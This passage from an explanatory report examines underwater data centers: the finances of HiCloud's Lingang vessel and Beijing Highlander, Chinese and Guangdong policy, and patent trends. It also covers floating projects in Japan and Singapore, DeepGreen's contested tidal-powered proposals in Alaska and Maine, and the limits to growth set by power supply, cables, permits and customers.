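For AI servers, keeping the chips busy matters far more financially than cooling them cheaply, because downtime could easily cancel the savings on cooling. At 2 million yuan each, 230 AI servers would cost 460 million yuan. If they stay useful for four years, they lose about 2.2 million yuan of value every week, so two weeks without power or data would cost as much as the cooling saves in a year.

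### Who is paying for it?

Public money probably helps the project's finances. Caixin reports that the government is paying out millions in subsidies in Lingang as the district's computing capacity grows, though HiCloud's share is unclear. In August 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, added the project to its second list of green technology demonstrations, according to Beijing Highlander. Being listed can make it easier to get government funds and cheap loans.

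A funding round of 50 million yuan brought the total HiCloud has raised to just over 100 million, according to Lin-gang Special Area. The full Lingang plan costs about 16 times that, so most of the money has to come from partners, lenders or the state.

Beijing Highlander's accounts contain little information about whether underwater data centers make money. Its half-year report lists HiCloud as a company in which it owns a stake, separately from the subsidiaries it controls. HiCloud's sales therefore don't normally count toward Highlander's revenue, and its profits or losses affect Highlander mainly through the value of that stake. Press reports often call Highlander HiCloud's parent, which doesn't match this listing.

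Highlander's business is small and uneven. In the first half of 2025, its revenue tripled to 487 million yuan and its net profit rose from 12.5 million to 34.1 million. But Stock Analysis' *Beijing Highlander Digital Technology Co., Ltd. (SHE:300065)* (2026) gives revenue of 716 million yuan for the full year, so the second half brought in less than half as much as the first. Revenue had fallen by 49% in 2024, and the 2025 total was still below the 902 million yuan of 2021. Such swings are common at companies that depend on a few large projects, and they are weak evidence of demand for underwater computing.

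Highlander would also struggle to pay for Lingang on its own. Its shareholders' equity was about 1.75 billion yuan in mid-2025, only slightly more than the cost of the full plan. In June 2026 its board approved applications to three banks for 250 million yuan of credit, according to Hailanxin's *Resolution of the 27th Meeting of the 6th Board of Directors* (2026). Even if all of that credit went to Lingang, it would cover less than a sixth of the plan's cost.

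Alex Cordovil, a research director at the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network that he sees projects like HiCloud's as a proof of concept, or even "just a marketing gimmick". Proof of concept fits the finances better, since a company looking only for publicity wouldn't need to install 192 racks and find tenants for them, and one looking for a quick return would have built on land. Highlander is aiming for more than 5 billion yuan in group revenue by 2027, about seven times its 2025 revenue.

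## Will underwater data centers spread?

Underwater data centers will probably spread, but slowly and mostly in China. Companies have proposed more than 100 times as much underwater capacity as anyone has built, and most of the proposed capacity has no confirmed customers or permits. By 2030, a few tens of megawatts in Chinese waters seems much more likely than several hundred.

| Project | Size | Stage in late 2026 |
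|---|---|---|
| Lingang, first phase | 2.3 MW | Running |
| Hainan, modules installed so far | Three or four modules, perhaps 1.5–4 MW | Running |
| Lingang, second phase | About 22 MW more | Planned, with work due to start in late 2026 |
| HiCloud's large wind-powered project | 500 MW | Agreement signed |
| Hainan, full plan | 100 modules | Planned |
| West of the Pearl River estuary, Guangdong | No figure | Provincial plan supports exploring the idea |
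| Cook Inlet, Alaska | About 100 MW | Developer wants a permit to study the site |
| Eastport, Maine | Up to 15 MW | Developer wants a permit to study the site |

### HiCloud's next projects

It is unclear whether construction of Lingang's second phase has begun. Caixin Global expected it to start in 2026, but Guancha's long description of the site in mid-November doesn't mention it. HiCloud has a reason to wait, since buying power directly from the wind farm would make the second phase much cheaper to run.

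The designers want each new module to have a capacity of 5 to 7 megawatts, two to three times that of the existing vessel. If a module still held 192 racks, each rack would draw roughly 26 to 36 kilowatts instead of 12. Air cooling becomes difficult at that density, so the designers would need either a bigger hull or liquid cooling. The first phase is therefore only a partial test of the modules that HiCloud hopes to sell. The plan is to link several of them at sites off the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas and around the Bohai Sea.

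The 500-megawatt agreement is much less certain. The Lingang project's partners signed it at the October 2025 launch event. Knapp, writing in 2026, says HiCloud "recently" signed an agreement to work on a data center of that size, probably the same agreement, but doesn't name the other parties or give a site, date or price. Chinese companies often sign framework agreements that state a shared intention and leave funding to later contracts, and this looks like one.

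At the second phase's planned cost per megawatt, a 500-megawatt data center would cost about 33 billion yuan, or 19 times Beijing Highlander's shareholders' equity. Supplying that much power on average would take nearly nine wind farms like the one at Lingang. Shanghai aims to have a total of 500 megawatts of directly connected wind, solar and biomass capacity by 2030. Even if all of it were offshore wind, it would produce less than a third of the power the data center needs.

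In Hainan, HiCloud has installed three or four of its 100 planned modules in about four years. At that rate, the rest would take almost a century.

### Building computing and power together

China's central government wants data centers and electricity supply to grow together. Under a policy that Caixin Global translates as "computing-power synergy", developers must plan very large AI clusters alongside the power infrastructure that will supply them. The cabinet included the idea in its annual work report in March 2026.

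The policy responds to a mismatch between data centers and their power supply in both timing and location. A company can build a data center in a year or two, but a long transmission line often takes longer, and China's best wind and solar sites are far from its biggest cities. In Lingang, where AI computing capacity was on course to double during 2026, grid operators have already doubled the number of high-voltage substations.

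One solution is to move the computing west, where there is plenty of power. Another is to put it beside new power plants on the coast, and an underwater data center in a wind farm is an extreme version of this.

Underwater data centers have competition on land, even within Lingang. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has added an 18-megawatt battery station to its data center there. Electricity in Shanghai can cost 4.6 times as much at peak hours as at the cheapest hours, so SenseTime uses software to predict demand and runs partly on stored power when prices are high. Its Lingang head, Zhang Xu, told Caixin Global that this had cut annual electricity costs by 7%. The underwater facility probably uses 4 to 12% less electricity than an efficient new site on land, so batteries and software can save about as much money as seawater cooling, without work at sea.

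### Guangdong's plan

Guangdong, the province around the Pearl River Delta, published a plan on November 26, 2026, for developing computing through 2030. According to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, the plan supports cities west of the Pearl River estuary in "exploring" the construction of underwater data centers. HiCloud tested its pod on that side of the estuary, near Zhuhai, in 2020.

The passage is short and gives no capacity, site or budget. In Chinese planning documents, "explore" usually means that local governments may try something but don't have to. The passage could still help a developer get a state bank loan or permission to use the sea.

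The same plan may do more for data centers on land. It calls for trials in which offshore wind, nuclear and hydrogen plants supply computing facilities directly, and for very large AI computing centers that use wind and nuclear power from Yangjiang, a coastal city in the west of the province. Nuclear plants run even when the wind drops, which would solve one of Lingang's main problems, but a plant on the coast can supply a nearby building as easily as a vessel on the seabed.

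### What do the patents show?

About 80% of the 168 patents in the November 2026 study are Chinese. From 2015 to 2020, most patents dealt with hulls, heat and power supply. Since 2021, more of them have covered groups of linked modules, on-site repair and combinations of energy sources. Guancha reports that Chinese applicants are strongest in modular construction and repair, while foreign applicants concentrate on environmentally friendly design and networks between regions.

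A company can get a patent without building the invention or finding a customer for it, so patent counts don't show whether underwater data centers work as a business. China has about 134 patents but at most five commercial vessels in the water. American applicants have far fewer patents in the sample, yet Microsoft ran the best-documented trial.

Chinese companies and institutes also have reasons to file patents that are unrelated to sales, such as promotions, grants and tax breaks. In a patent count, a small improvement to a pipe fitting counts as much as a new cooling system. And a patent filed only in China doesn't stop anyone from using the same design in Norway or South Korea.

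### Asian projects outside China

South Korea ranks second in the patent study, and its patents mainly cover ways to install the vessels and build their structures. Its state ocean research institute has been developing a pilot off Ulsan, an industrial city on the southeast coast. The pilot is still a research project, as HiCloud's pod near Zhuhai was.

Japan and Singapore have chosen to float their servers instead. Kshetri's *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* describes a data center in shipping containers that opened on a floating platform near Yokohama in 2025. Solar panels on the platform power it, batteries store the surplus, and the test runs until March 2027. Relying on solar panels on the platform suits only small loads, because panels in Japan produce very roughly 30 watts per square meter averaged over the year. Lingang's 2.3 megawatts would need about 8 hectares of them.

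Keppel's four-story floating data center in Singapore, due to open in 2028, is a commercial project. Singapore has very little spare land, which gives Keppel a strong reason to build offshore, but its seas are warm all year, so Keppel gets less help with cooling than HiCloud does. A floating design lets technicians reach the servers without opening a sealed vessel, which may be why both countries prefer it.

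### The American proposals

The most disputed plans are in the United States. DeepGreen Holdings, managed by the Massachusetts real estate developer Louis Wolfson, wants to run underwater data centers on tidal power in Alaska and Maine. It created a separate company for each site in January 2026. In February, both companies applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses tidal power projects.

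The Alaskan site is in Cook Inlet, near the town of Nikiski. *Updates on DeepGreen's underwater data center project* (Boettger, 2026) describes a project of roughly 100 megawatts with 330 to 350 tidal turbines. The servers would sit in 66 "hives" that release heat through copper-nickel fins, according to Inletkeeper's *The DeepGreen Cook Inlet Data Center Toolkit* (2026). Inletkeeper is a local environmental group that opposes the project, and Boettger writes for it. Boettger compares the proposal with a 24-megawatt facility off Shanghai, but China has built only 2.3 megawatts there, so the Alaskan project would be more than 40 times as large as what has been built.

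The site in Maine is off Eastport, a small fishing port on the Canadian border. DeepGreen first proposed 51 megawatts there. FERC found both applications deficient, the Alaskan one by June and the Maine one in July. The Maine Monitor reported that regulators asked why the Maine project needed 400 acres, what its server pods would be made of and where one of its cables would lead. DeepGreen then cut the project to at most 15 megawatts and 27 acres (11 hectares), according to Bangor Daily News (2026), which puts the cost at $100 million. That estimate looks low because it works out to about $7 million per megawatt, less than the roughly $9 million planned for Lingang, even though DeepGreen would also need tidal turbines.

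### What would the permits allow?

DeepGreen has applied for preliminary permits, which would last 48 months and wouldn't allow construction. FERC's *At-Sea Development, LLC; Notice of Preliminary Permit Application Accepted for Filing*, a notice about another tidal project, explains that the sole purpose of such a permit is to give its holder priority in applying for a license at the site. Wolfson calls it "a license to study." Developers have let many American tidal permits lapse without building anything.

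FERC accepted the Maine application on August 19. Common Dreams' *Trump Regulators Issue Key Permit for Proposed $100 Million Underwater Data Center* reported that FERC had approved a permit, but FERC had only confirmed that the application was complete. A week later, The Maine Monitor's *Eastport Planning Board recommends city adopt ordinance to permanently ban data centers* reported that "nothing has been approved."

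The public could comment on the Maine application until October 19 and on the Alaskan one until November 2. On November 18, The Maine Monitor's *DeepGreen responds to Eastport permit review comments* reported that the company was answering objections and that newly elected city councilors also opposed the project. FERC therefore seems not to have decided on the Maine permit by then, and it probably had not decided on the Alaskan one so soon after the comment deadline.

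### Who objects, and why?

Tribal nations and environmental groups oppose both projects, according to Michigan Public. The Passamaquoddy community of Sipayik is just over two miles from the Maine site, according to Maine Sunday Telegram's *Could an underwater AI-data center come to Maine?* (2026). At a public meeting, Dwayne Tomah, who directs the tribe's museum in Sipayik, urged residents to fight a project that he said threatened sacred waters for financial gain. In Alaska, the local borough government, a fishing alliance and the conservation group Center for Biological Diversity have asked to become formal parties to the case.

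Many of the objections are about whales. *DeepGreen proposed data center would put Cook Inlet beluga whales in peril* (Keller, 2026) reports that only 331 beluga whales remain in Cook Inlet. TechRadar's *'We're deeply concerned': Underwater AI data centers proposed for Maine and Alaska* says the Gulf of Maine is linked to critical habitat for the endangered North Atlantic right whale. The article also says whales rely on echolocation, which is true of belugas but not of right whales. Steady machine noise could still be a problem for right whales because they call to each other at low frequencies.

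The turbines are probably a bigger threat to the whales than the servers are. DeepGreen would put hundreds of them in a narrow channel, and nobody knows how loud so many would be. Inletkeeper doesn't oppose tidal power itself and supports a nearby pilot by Ocean Renewable Power Company (ORPC), which Homer News' *Marine energy developer pursues Cook Inlet tidal project* describes as two devices with a combined capacity of 1.98 megawatts. DeepGreen wants to install over 150 times as many turbines.

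Nathan Curtis, who fishes and farms seafood near Eastport, Maine, told FERC that warm water from the project could damage the seabed habitats that local fisheries depend on. Wolfson replied in an email to local reporters that he had worked on coasts for 40 years and respected working waterfronts too much to threaten them. He has also cited China's underwater data centers as a precedent, according to The Working Waterfront. They are a reasonable precedent for cooling servers with seawater, but not for using tidal power, since neither runs on it.

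### Can the tides power it?

If each Cook Inlet turbine has a capacity of about 1 megawatt, as ORPC's comparable model does, the 330 to 350 turbines would need to run at about 30% of capacity to average 100 megawatts, which is plausible in strong currents. The current stops each time the tide turns, about four times a day, and Wolfson plans to cover these gaps with short-term storage. Running 100 megawatts of servers for an hour takes 100 megawatt-hours, which large batteries can supply.

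The weaker tides around each half moon are harder to compensate for. A turbine's output depends on the cube of the current's speed, so if the current runs at 60 to 70% of its spring-tide speed, the turbines produce only about a fifth to a third as much. Getting through several such days would take thousands of megawatt-hours of storage. The alternative is the grid, but Inletkeeper says 100 megawatts is twice the average peak demand of the entire Kenai Peninsula. In Maine, DeepGreen's filing rules out a connection to the public grid.

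The design seems to be at an early stage. DeepGreen's application for Maine describes a platform made to fit ORPC's turbines, but ORPC's chief executive, Stuart Davies, told reporters that the two companies had never discussed it. The Bangor Daily News wrote in March that it was unclear whether the developer had the expertise or the money to proceed. These doubts are a stronger reason than the environmental objections to expect that DeepGreen won't build.

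### What limits growth?

The sea has plenty of room for data centers, since Lingang's vessel covers only about 160 square meters of seabed, but good sites are scarcer. They need cool water, shelter from the worst waves and a nearby city with demand for computing, and they must be clear of shipping lanes, fishing grounds and nature reserves.

China has enough offshore wind for many more projects. If a tenth of the growth expected in its data centers by 2030 went under the sea, those centers would total about 2,000 megawatts. At the ratio planned for Lingang, 24 megawatts of data center to a 200-megawatt wind farm, they would need about 17,000 megawatts of turbines. China had more than 40,000 megawatts of offshore wind at the end of 2024. But developers are building new wind farms farther out, where repairs take longer. A crew boat that reaches Lingang in half an hour would need two and a half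 hours to reach a site 50 kilometers from shore.

Cables are a harder limit to overcome than turbines. On a calm day, all the electricity has to come from land, so the cable to shore and the substation behind it have to be large enough to run every server. Nearby wind turbines can therefore reduce the electricity an underwater data center draws from the grid, but they don't save much on the grid connection. At 35 kilovolts, a 500-megawatt project would need about 20 cables, each able to supply Lingang's full planned capacity. Engineers would instead use a higher voltage, which requires large transformers at sea.

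Permits will slow growth more in the United States than in China, where a city government can approve use of the sea within months. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity told Michigan Public that any federal permit for an underwater data center must satisfy the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews. A Senate bill would weaken protections for water and endangered species. Maine may add its own restrictions. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said she would sign a ban on data centers, O'Connor reports in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. State and local bans may not apply to the seabed, but they could block the onshore buildings and cables a project needs.

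A lack of customers may limit the spread of underwater data centers more than anything else. Companies that train the largest AI models want hundreds of megawatts in one place and frequent access to their hardware, and the underwater modules offer neither. Customers with less urgent work can use data centers in western China, where electricity often costs 0.3 to 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.75 at Lingang. For a 24-megawatt facility, that difference comes to at least 70 million yuan a year, more than the roughly 46 million yuan that the developers' claimed electricity savings would be worth. The most likely customers are companies that need servers close to a big coastal city, and HiCloud has to compete for them with ordinary data centers a few kilometers inland.
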